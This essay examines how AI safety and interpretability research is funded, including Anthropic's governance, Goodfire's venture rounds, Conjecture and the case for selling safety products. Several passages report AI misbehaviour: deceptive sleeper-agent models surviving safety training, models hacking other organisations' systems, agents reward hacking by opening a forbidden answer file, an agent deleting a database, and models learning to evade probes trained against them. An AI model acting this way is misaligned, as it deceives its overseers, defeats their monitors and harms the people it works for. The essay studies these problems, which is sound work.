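A research team's priorities can change even when its funding is steady. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, the separate, simpler networks that Anthropic had used to break a model's activity into patterns. DeepMind had invested heavily in them and released a large free collection, Gemma Scope, for other researchers.

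The team had tested whether these networks helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's activity. The probe did better, particularly on prompts unlike those in its training data. By the end of 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer a whole network and was choosing problems where it could measure progress.

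The team gave its results, not money, as the reason. A charity with a three-year grant for sparse autoencoders might have had to persuade its donor before changing course, or might have continued because the grant was for that work. Researchers at a rich company can admit that a method is disappointing and keep their jobs, which is an advantage of this kind of funding. But outsiders who had built projects on DeepMind's tools had no say in the decision, although DeepMind didn't abandon them and released a second Gemma Scope in December 2025. An executive could redirect such a team just as easily for worse reasons, and outsiders might hear only that priorities had changed.

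### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main safeguard against making decisions for bad reasons is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is meant to have five members with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that the trust chose one of the five directors at the time, so its power has since grown as planned.

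NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust's influence comes from choosing the people who oversee management. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee itself, though the directors it elects presumably could, since that is normally a board's job. It also doesn't set budgets and can't order Anthropic to give interpretability more chips.

The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees agree with it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

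The Trust's membership has also changed. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was a trustee in 2023 but has since left, as has Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a statement that Anthropic published, Robinson said the leadership's commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, is now the chair. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board has a safety and risk committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

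Ordinary shareholders have very little power over any of this. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) objects that they must trust the founders. This probably benefits safety research, because a fund manager who wanted to close a team that earns nothing could not force the company to do so. The arrangement protects the research much less against pressure from customers, rivals and the cost of chips. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Boston 25 News), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

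Anthropic also assesses its own progress in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. The Trust adds a closing commentary. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for developing more dangerous models. According to Sarah Myers West in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Anthropic originally pledged to stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them.

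A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. By 2026 the company also had far more revenue to lose.

Later that year, on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. This followed incidents in which AI models from several companies had ignored instructions and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI also paused some training that summer. These pauses must have cost something, so the companies' safety commitments aren't empty. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was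 safe to resume.

### Does selling at the frontier make a race worse?

Anthropic's case for competing at all starts from the claim that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems, which only customers and investors can pay for. Anthropic (2026) repeats this claim from the company's early statement of principles.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a good example in 2023. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, then tested whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned them not to assume that it would survive. In related experiments they published in January 2024, the deceptive behaviour did survive, and it was most persistent in the largest models, so a lab with only small models could have been too optimistic about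 safety training.

The other argument is that a successful company has influence, because governments will listen to it and it can show rivals that safety measures are affordable. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a comparable framework within nine months. Dario Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If they do, competition would push every company to build such models.

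Critics answer that another strong competitor makes every company hurry. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company which holds back for a week gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. Competitors can also weaken each other's safety standards. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones, and a year later Anthropic dropped its pledge partly because of what its competitors might do.

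Critics can also point to Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz reports that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

Anthropic can reply that it has held back before. It trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and didn't release it, and OpenAI started the boom that November anyway. This supports the view that one company's restraint changes little, and suggests that Anthropic could have slowed things by a few months at most, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's later releases did no harm. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little", though not much,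 and points out that few companies are really at the frontier.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Take Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety and treat the other 94% of its research computing as adding to the race. Let f be the part of that 94% which really speeds up the field, because rivals wouldn't have made the same advances just as soon. For the benefit to outweigh the harm, each unit of safety computing must do this many times as much good as a unit that speeds up the field does harm:

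(94 × f) ÷ 6

The answer is almost 16 if all of it speeds up the field, and about 1.6 if only a tenth does. This calculation leaves out Anthropic's influence on its rivals, for better or worse, and the benefits to customers of using the models. It also treats all safety research as equally useful. Still, most of the disagreement is about f, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

People at every frontier company can tell themselves that f is small, since the others would go ahead without them. They might each be right and still produce a race that none of them wants. Anthropic has responded by calling for a way to slow or pause frontier development that everyone could verify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Altman and Elon Musk have echoed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But Anthropic has told investors that although it will let in outside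 evaluators regardless, it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

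## Venture capital for interpretability and safety companies

An interpretability company can sell its tools to every frontier company without competing with any of them. Until it has enough customers, it needs outside funding, which investors have readily provided. Between August 2024 and February 2026, they put $207 million into Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024.

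### How a venture fund makes its return

A venture capital firm mostly invests money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, who typically commit it to a fund for about ten years. The firm uses the fund to buy shares in perhaps 20 or 30 young companies, most of which will return little or nothing. It takes a yearly fee and part of any profit.

Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

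| Companies | Result | The fund gets back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fail | $0 |
| 6 | Return what the fund put in | $30M |
| 3 | Return three times as much | $45M |
| 1 | Returns 40 times as much | $200M |
| **20** | | **$275M** |

Without the one great success, the fund would get back only $75 million of its $100 million. Even with it, the return is about 10.6% a year before fees if all the money goes in at the start and comes out after ten years. Shares in large American companies have returned nearly as much over the long run. So a venture investor wants every company in the fund to have some chance of becoming that great success.

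Venture investors need a company to grow fast. They expect it to spend their money on growth and to raise more at a higher price, commonly within about two years. They also need a buyer for their shares before their fund closes, which means selling the whole company or listing it on a stock market. A firm of 30 people that earned just enough from consulting to pay for its own research indefinitely might delight its researchers, but the fund would have shares that nobody wanted to buy.

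### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire was founded in 2024, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, had previously founded a recruiting company. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded the DeepMind team for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the steps inside a network. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) reported a $7 million seed round, usually a company's first substantial sale of shares, and described Goodfire as a public benefit corporation that would sell developers tools to debug and edit their models.

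| Date | Round | Amount | Led by | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7M | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50M | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150M | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's funding rounds came eight and ten months apart, instead of the usual two years. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) appeared a month after Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Many specialists were discouraged at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that different teams mapped the same model and got different maps, and that a pattern labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.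 Goodfire still listed sparse autoencoders among its researchers' achievements when it announced the round. A venture investor can reasonably back a method that most experts doubt, because the fund needs only a few of its investments to succeed.

Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire's $50 million Series A, or 2% of the round, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. His endorsement may have mattered more to the other investors than Anthropic's money.

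Goodfire's Series B is close in size to Coefficient's grant to Resolution later the same year, but Goodfire sold roughly an eighth of the company to raise it.

### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the Series B, names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners but doesn't disclose any revenue or how much these partners pay. By then, Goodfire had moved from Ember, a platform for reading and editing a model's internal activity, to what it called a model design environment. It now sells Silico, in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

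Safety companies may find a market in the life sciences because some biological models have learned things that biologists don't know. Goodfire's tools have extracted biological concepts from Evo 2, Arc's model trained on DNA. Goodfire also examined a model built by the company Prima Mente and reports finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A drug company might pay a lot for such findings even if it isn't concerned about AI safety.

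The Japanese company Rakuten uses Goodfire's methods in a live product, according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The methods detect personal data one token at a time, so that Rakuten can avoid sending private information where it shouldn't go. Goodfire's staff told the podcast Latent Space that the probes they use for such work add almost no delay. A probe takes little extra computation because it reads activity the model has already computed.

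The same technique can catch an AI agent cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) described a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Goodfire built probes to detect the signal as the agent works, and published the full paper.

A buyer would also need to know how often such a monitor is wrong. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and cheats in 1,000 of them. A probe with invented but respectable figures catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest actions:

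real alarms = 90% × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 1% × 999,000 = 9,990

Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. A customer could still use the probe as a first filter and have a slower, more expensive model check whatever it flags, but then the cost of those checks matters as much as the cost of the probe.

The customers who most need monitoring can also build it themselves. Google uses its own probes to catch misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic uses probes to flag problems before an answer reaches the user. To sell to them, Goodfire has to be clearly better than their in-house teams or cheaper than hiring one.

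### What its investors need

If $1.25 billion was Goodfire's value after the Series B, the investors' sum looks like this:

share bought = $150M ÷ $1,250M = 12%

tenfold return = 10 × $150M = $1.5B

company value needed = $1.5B ÷ 12% = $12.5B

revenue needed, at 20 times revenue = $12.5B ÷ 20 = $625M a year

Goodfire didn't say whether the valuation included the new money. If it didn't, the investors bought 10.7%, and the company would have to be worth $14 billion.

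Buyers pay 20 times revenue only for a company that is still growing very fast. To be worth $12.5 billion at ten times revenue, Goodfire would need revenue of $1.25 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in 2024.

Dilution raises the target further. If Goodfire sells 15% of itself in each of two more rounds, the Series B investors end up with less:

remaining share = 12% × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 8.7%

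company value needed = $1.5B ÷ 8.67% ≈ $17.3B

revenue needed, at 20 times revenue ≈ $865M a year

*Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives a price of $1,000 a month for the company's machine-learning research agent. Earning $625 million a year at that price would take about 52,000 subscriptions, many times the number of people who do interpretability research. It would take only 125 contracts worth $5 million a year each, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Goodfire therefore has to sell to ordinary software developers or to industries such as medicine, and probably to both.

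An investor who invests at a $1.25 billion valuation in a research company with no published revenue is hoping for something like ten times its money, although not every investor needs that return from every company.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI might have given Goodfire's investors an early exit. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were investigating security breaches by the company's own models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家 adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement.

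At $5 billion, the Series B investors' 12% would have been worth $600 million, four times what they had paid months earlier. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Independence also matters for safety. Anthropic and Google would have been very unlikely to let OpenAI's employees examine the inside of their models, so a sale would probably have restricted Goodfire's best tools to one company.

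Goodfire could refuse the offer because it had money in the bank and a rising reputation. A company with only four months of cash left might have had to accept. Because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, it can also turn down a high price for the sake of its mission if its founders and investors want to.

OpenAI and Goodfire agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

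Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. They promise "deep access" but don't specify what that includes. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but readers can easily check the complaint against the announcements. Goodfire also has a conflict of interest, because OpenAI recently tried to buy it and could become one of its largest customers. METR doesn't share this conflict, as it takes no money from AI companies. OpenAI's rules for assessors, which cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, may help. Goodfire's task is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, and helping OpenAI debug its models is fine as long as nobody mistakes that for an independent verdict on them.

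### Research on investors' money

Venture money has let Goodfire work on models that a small charity could not afford to study. Anthropic's 2023 breakthrough concerned a model with 512 neurons, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking, which Goodfire has studied, has a trillion parameters. To analyse one layer of it, Goodfire's engineers recorded the model's activity on 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes of storage even after compression, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*. At 100 tokens a second, the recording alone would have taken 347 days, so they had to build much faster software.

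Some of Goodfire's research has no obvious buyer. For example, on 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI, published a long essay on whether people can understand single neurons. Since 2022, most interpretability researchers had thought that single neurons were hard to understand because of superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. Cammarata helped propose that explanation but now thinks it was mostly a misreading.

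Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed shapes rather than an arbitrary mixture, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell. He argues that neurons grow by generalising. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

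In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four percentage points either way, and misjudging what counts as one meaning could shift it much more. Mowshowitz quotes preliminary results for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of the units had one main function, 7% had two related functions and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the models and tools are different.

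Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but doubts that they can be sure they have the complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe, because the danger may lie in combinations of neurons, and there are vastly more of those than there are neurons. Cammarata replies, in effect, that errors should become easier to spot as researchers explain more neurons, because each new explanation has to fit all the others. He says he has found similar results in models with trillions of parameters and has promised a companion paper on them. Until other teams can repeat the work, Nanda's caution seems right.

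Several OpenAI employees called the essay a historic event, but specialists were less enthusiastic. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Basic research that Goodfire gave away may therefore have raised the company's price. Investors who understand this will tolerate a good deal of curiosity-driven work. They also gain from bold claims that nobody has checked yet, which is a reason to be a little more sceptical of a start-up's essay than a university's.

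### Using interpretability to train models

Goodfire's more commercial research has caused a sharper disagreement. Most safety researchers use interpretability to inspect a model after training. Goodfire also uses it during training to influence what the model learns.

Critics fear that training models against interpretability tools will make the tools unreliable. Suppose a probe detects deception and developers penalise the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by being deceptive in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the model looks safer but the probe no longer works. Some call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", because any inspection method that developers train against may stop being reliable.

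In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath agrees that naive versions fail in this way. To reduce a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), his colleagues ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's readings as rewards. This prevented the model being trained from evading the probe by changing its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell by half and that the probe still detected them in the trained model after billions of tokens.

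Using a frozen copy prevents one way of evading detection, but the model might still learn to write falsehoods that the copy reads as true. The experiment found no sign of this, which is encouraging, but hallucination is a fairly gentle test because a model gains little by hiding it. A model trained to win at a task where cheating is strongly rewarded would have more to gain from hiding what it does.

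Goodfire has since tried a case like that, which Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Its researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe for reward hacking to penalise them sharply reduced the cheating. It has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. One of the researchers expects the signals to be cleaner in larger models, but those models may also be better at evading them.

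McGrath proposes addressing the wider worry by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This would work if the two sets fail in different ways, but nobody yet knows how different they would have to be. Charities could also study this question, but Goodfire's investors give it a particular reason to want the method to work, because a company that can fix a customer's model will probably earn more than one that can only report what's wrong with it.

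### Conjecture's earlier attempt

Conjecture tried to pay for alignment research with venture capital well before Goodfire existed. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched it in London in 2022. Their launch announcement named Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Sam Bankman-Fried and the founders of Stripe among their backers. Conjecture's founders thought a company could grow faster than a charity, and they planned to sell products built on their own models. A 2023 critique on the EA Forum put the total raised at about $10 million, a twentieth of what Goodfire has raised since.

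Conjecture's researchers used this money to do good interpretability work. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues reported early experiments with sparse autoencoders, ten months before Anthropic's much better-known paper on the same idea. Sharkey then left to help found Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire.

By 2023 Conjecture had turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow and check. It was also selling Verbalize, a tool for transcribing speech. Customers who want a transcript don't need alignment research, so the product could help the research only by making a profit, and it had many competitors, including good free software. In late 2024 Conjecture set out a plan for "cognitive software", with tools for building reliable programs out of AI models, but it had not yet shown that its sales could support a research team.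 By then Leahy and Alfour were also campaigning for limits on the development of powerful AI, which could put off the technology investors whose money the company still needed.

Conjecture was small, and one of its backers collapsed during the company's first year, so its experience doesn't settle whether venture-funded safety companies can work. But its interpretability research survived mainly because the people doing it moved elsewhere. Goodfire is in a better position because its customers buy interpretability itself. If sales disappoint, though, it too may have to drop any work customers aren't paying for.

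### Investors with a safety aim

Some investors want a return but choose companies for their effect on AI safety. Juniper Ventures, which specialises in such companies, invested in both Goodfire's seed round and its Series B. Halcyon Futures gives new charities up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million in companies, sometimes much more, according to Manifund. Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million from others. Macroscopic, which invested early in Anthropic under a former name, also buys shares in companies.

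Safety-minded funds have the most influence when a company is just starting. An investment of $5 million would have covered most of Goodfire's seed round but only 3% of its Series B. Larger firms led all three of Goodfire's rounds, and the lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms. Safety-minded funds can help a company get started and introduce it to sympathetic backers, but they can't protect its research once investors with different aims own most of the shares.

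A venture fund with a safety aim still owes its backers a return within the fund's lifetime. A foundation that invests its own money can wait longer or accept a lower return for research it values, but it may acquire a financial interest in companies that its policy grantees want to regulate.

Coefficient Giving addressed that conflict on 22 October 2026. By default, all shares from its and Good Ventures' investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Coefficient wants its funding of AI policy to be independent of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. By the end of 2027, according to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies, although grants will remain its main way of giving.

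This is a sensible rule. If Coefficient Giving paid for a campaign to make AI companies buy independent monitoring while it owned part of a monitoring company, opponents would say, with some justification, that it was creating its own market. It also bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list.

The bed-net charity takes on the investment risk in place of Coefficient. It must sell its shares in young companies before it can spend the money on nets. Selling may take years, and some of the shares will end up worthless. In the meantime the charity will need its ordinary donors, and one of the biggest is Good Ventures. In August 2026, Coefficient announced $212 million from Good Ventures for the charity's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares do very well, Good Ventures could give the charity less in future, so it might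 still benefit indirectly. Good Ventures could avoid this by ignoring the shares when it decides its malaria grants.

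## The case for and against selling products to fund alignment research

Conjecture hoped that a transcription tool would earn enough to pay for its alignment research, while Goodfire sells the interpretability work itself. People defend both plans by saying that products can fund safety, but the plans rest on different claims. Conjecture relied on cross-subsidy, in which the product only has to make money. Goodfire also relies on transfer, the idea that what a company learns from today's products helps make more capable future systems safe. Transfer doesn't require profit, since a monitoring tool can teach researchers a great deal while losing money.

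### What a cross-subsidy costs

Suppose a company wants to spend $5 million a year on alignment research and needs a $6 million team to build and sell its product. Its gross margin is 70%, so it keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of serving customers, such as computing and support. With these invented figures, the company covers its costs when:

sales = ($5M + $6M) ÷ 0.70 ≈ $15.7M a year

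The first $8.6 million of sales covers only the product team and the cost of serving customers. At $10 million in sales, $1 million goes to research, and the company must raise the other $4 million from investors or donors. If the margin is 50%, which is plausible for software that constantly calls expensive AI models, the sales needed to fund the research in full rise to $22 million.

A donor could fund the same research for $5 million, while the company needs more than three times that amount in sales. If sales fall 10% short of the target, the company loses $1.1 million of gross profit. Its managers can't easily cut the product team's budget without losing more sales, so they will probably cut the research budget instead, by 22%.

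Managers of a company that sells products to fund research will spend most of their time on the product, and would be irresponsible not to, because a late release, unlike a late paper, threatens everyone's salary. Before Apollo Research had a product, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, warned in a comment that a company building a product merely to subsidise research might move its best people to the product because the company's survival depends on it. He considered the incentives towards profit, which include investors, status and growth, much more tangible than those towards safety. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay that collects arguments on both sides, quotes his fear that "it's very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment". Such decisions are hard to reverse later, since some investors will have joined only for the product and some staff will only want to ship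 it.

Someone replied that Hobbhahn was comparing these companies with researchers who didn't have to worry about money, and that most alignment researchers did. That was a fair answer at the time. In 2026 it is still a good one for a team that Coefficient Giving has turned down, but it is less convincing for a team that Coefficient would readily fund.

Consulting is a milder form of cross-subsidy. According to *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, the software consultancy AE Studio hires technical people for client work mostly unrelated to alignment, and hopes to launch alignment start-ups from within. A consultancy doesn't need a product team or an investor who wants to sell their stake within ten years. But it sells its staff's hours, so it can't increase its research budget much without hiring more consultants.

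Transfer makes the target easier to reach. Suppose half of the product team's work is as useful for safety as research would have been. The $6 million team then does $3 million worth of safety work, and the company needs only $2 million of separate research to do as much good as before:

sales = ($2M + $6M) ÷ 0.70 ≈ $11.4M a year

If five sixths of the work transferred, the company could drop its separate research and cover its costs at $8.6 million. Nobody can measure that fraction so precisely, and a manager who is short of money has an incentive to overestimate it.

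### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

By January 2026, Hobbhahn had decided that transfer was high enough in some fields. *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) argues that companies can sell tools that are profitable and also make AGI (artificial general intelligence) meaningfully safer. He defines AGI as systems that can automate AI safety research, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less sure that the argument holds for much more capable systems. He published the essay alongside Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a company, so he was defending a decision he had already made.

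He starts from the premise that what customers want overlaps with what safety requires. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, so many of today's tools should still work on it. Even if people can no longer follow a future model's reasoning, they will probably be able to read the code it writes for some time. He also expects solutions to common problems to help with rare ones. A monitor that stops an agent leaking a company's private data needs much of the same technology as one that catches an agent scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing aligned). Access controls that stop a malicious employee also restrict a misaligned model. The common problems produce far more data, so a company can improve its tools much faster by working on them.

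Hobbhahn calls this premise "load-bearing" and says that people who think alignment depends on a theoretical breakthrough shouldn't accept his conclusion. In its favour, he points out that researchers have seen "baby versions" of several predicted failures since late 2024, and that ordinary users have begun to see them too, for example when an agent deleted a database on the coding platform Replit. So customers already have problems related to the ones safety researchers worry about. The same solutions may not work later, because an agent that recognises a monitor and plans around it is much harder to stop than a careless one. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research expects future models to be much harder to align than current ones, and warns that evaluations of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

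Hobbhahn also assumes the market will be large. Security makes up about 5% to 10% of the market for information technology, and he thinks safety could take a similar share of the AI market, or much less if alignment turns out to be easy. Before he founded Goodfire, Eric Ho similarly expected risk and compliance to take a mid to high single-digit percentage of spending on AI. But a large market doesn't help much unless customers pay for work that transfers to alignment research, and they could instead spend all their money on compliance paperwork and filters for rude answers.

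Hobbhahn also argues that automated safety research will need a lot of capital. He expected that such work could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would provide money faster than philanthropists would. A few months later, Coefficient's grant to Resolution showed that a donor can also be quick and generous. His argument is still reasonable for groups without such a donor, and he wanted philanthropists to pay for automated research that has no business case.

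Finally, Hobbhahn has to explain why people who care about safety should build these products. If there is money in it, ordinary entrepreneurs could do the work, and safety researchers could concentrate on problems nobody will pay to solve. Hobbhahn answers that a market can take years to appear even when people would buy the product, and that most people who understand the risks work at charities or frontier companies. He adds that a company which only reacts to its customers will prepare only for failures that have already happened. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, in an essay for BlueDot Impact, support the point about timing with the example of Stripe. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but nobody founded a company that made it easy for software developers to accept payments until Stripe in 2010.

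Monitoring doesn't support this last premise well. Ho had already counted quite a few start-ups that monitored machine-learning models and had raised roughly $50 million to $100 million. He also expected competition from Datadog and New Relic, which monitor ordinary software, so customers could buy some kind of monitor even if Apollo didn't sell one. Hobbhahn needs the narrower claim that Apollo will look for scheming, while an ordinary vendor would wait until a customer asked for it. That seems plausible, and buyers can check it by testing what each product detects.

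### Research that doesn't fit, and companies that drift

Hobbhahn says a lot of safety research should stay in charities or governments. Theoretical research has no obvious buyer, so a company doing it would be forced into other work, and he thinks groups such as MIRI probably shouldn't be for-profit. He says the same of most governance work, though consultants might help AI companies manage risk better. Some research could earn a little money but never enough to interest investors, and he would put it in a charity, a small consultancy or a division that a larger organisation is willing to run at a loss.

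Even a company in a suitable field can get "pulled sideways". It might sell safety evaluations to frontier companies, then find that they pay more for capability tests or for reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks that make models more capable. Or it might find too few frontier companies to sustain it and adapt its tools for ordinary businesses, with no good reason to expect the work to transfer. Hobbhahn's earlier comment described almost the same path, so he still stands by the warning, but he has become more optimistic that some products avoid that path.

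He also admits that he worries about his own motivated reasoning. A manager can nearly always argue that a profitable detour will eventually help safety, for example by saying that a bigger company can afford a bigger research team. Sometimes this will be true, and he concedes that it is hard to tell when.

One reader of his essay thought founders should worry about this less and change products until something sells, then build the safety product a year later with more money and a larger team. This plan is a delayed cross-subsidy, and it requires the founders to turn a successful company away from whatever made it successful. They might manage that if they control their board, but probably not if they have sold most of their shares.

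### What customers can teach a safety company

Mawby and Landes call revenue "a reality check". They argue that a research group can continue for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers that its work matters, but a company soon finds out if nobody wants what it makes. Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, disagrees. In a passage quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, she argues that charities' incentives are slightly distorted but companies' are massively distorted, because customers usually want to improve their own lives rather than the world. The BlueDot essay replies that researchers also chase conference papers and grantmakers' approval, and that moving away from the original mission may be an improvement if that mission was misguided.

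Customer feedback is most useful for failures that customers notice. If an agent deletes a database, the customer will complain the same day, and engineers can test a fix within the week. But a customer whose monitor would miss a scheming agent has nothing to complain about, perhaps for years, and will renew the contract. Sales are therefore evidence that a monitor is convenient and catches common mistakes, but they show almost nothing about whether it would prevent a rare disaster. The seller has to test for that at its own expense, without any customer asking for it.

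The comparison with cybersecurity has a related weakness, because companies have less reason to buy protection against an AI catastrophe than against a breach. A company that suffers a breach bears much of the cost, but if its AI helped cause a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion essay for Transformer, Geoff Ralston points out that cybersecurity is a $300 billion industry and that the internet economy depends on it. He accepts, however, that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems. Ralston founded the Safe AI Fund, which has invested in Apollo, and he donates to METR.

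*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* suggests that lawsuits and regulation could make companies pay for the harm they cause. It gives the example of xAI, which restricted Grok's image generator after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised deepfakes. Character.AI announced new safety features only after families had sued over teenagers' suicides. But those victims were identifiable and could go to court within months or years, and lawsuits would not help much after a catastrophe. Under this argument, the market for safety products also depends on good laws, and most people working on those laws need grants because they have nothing to sell.

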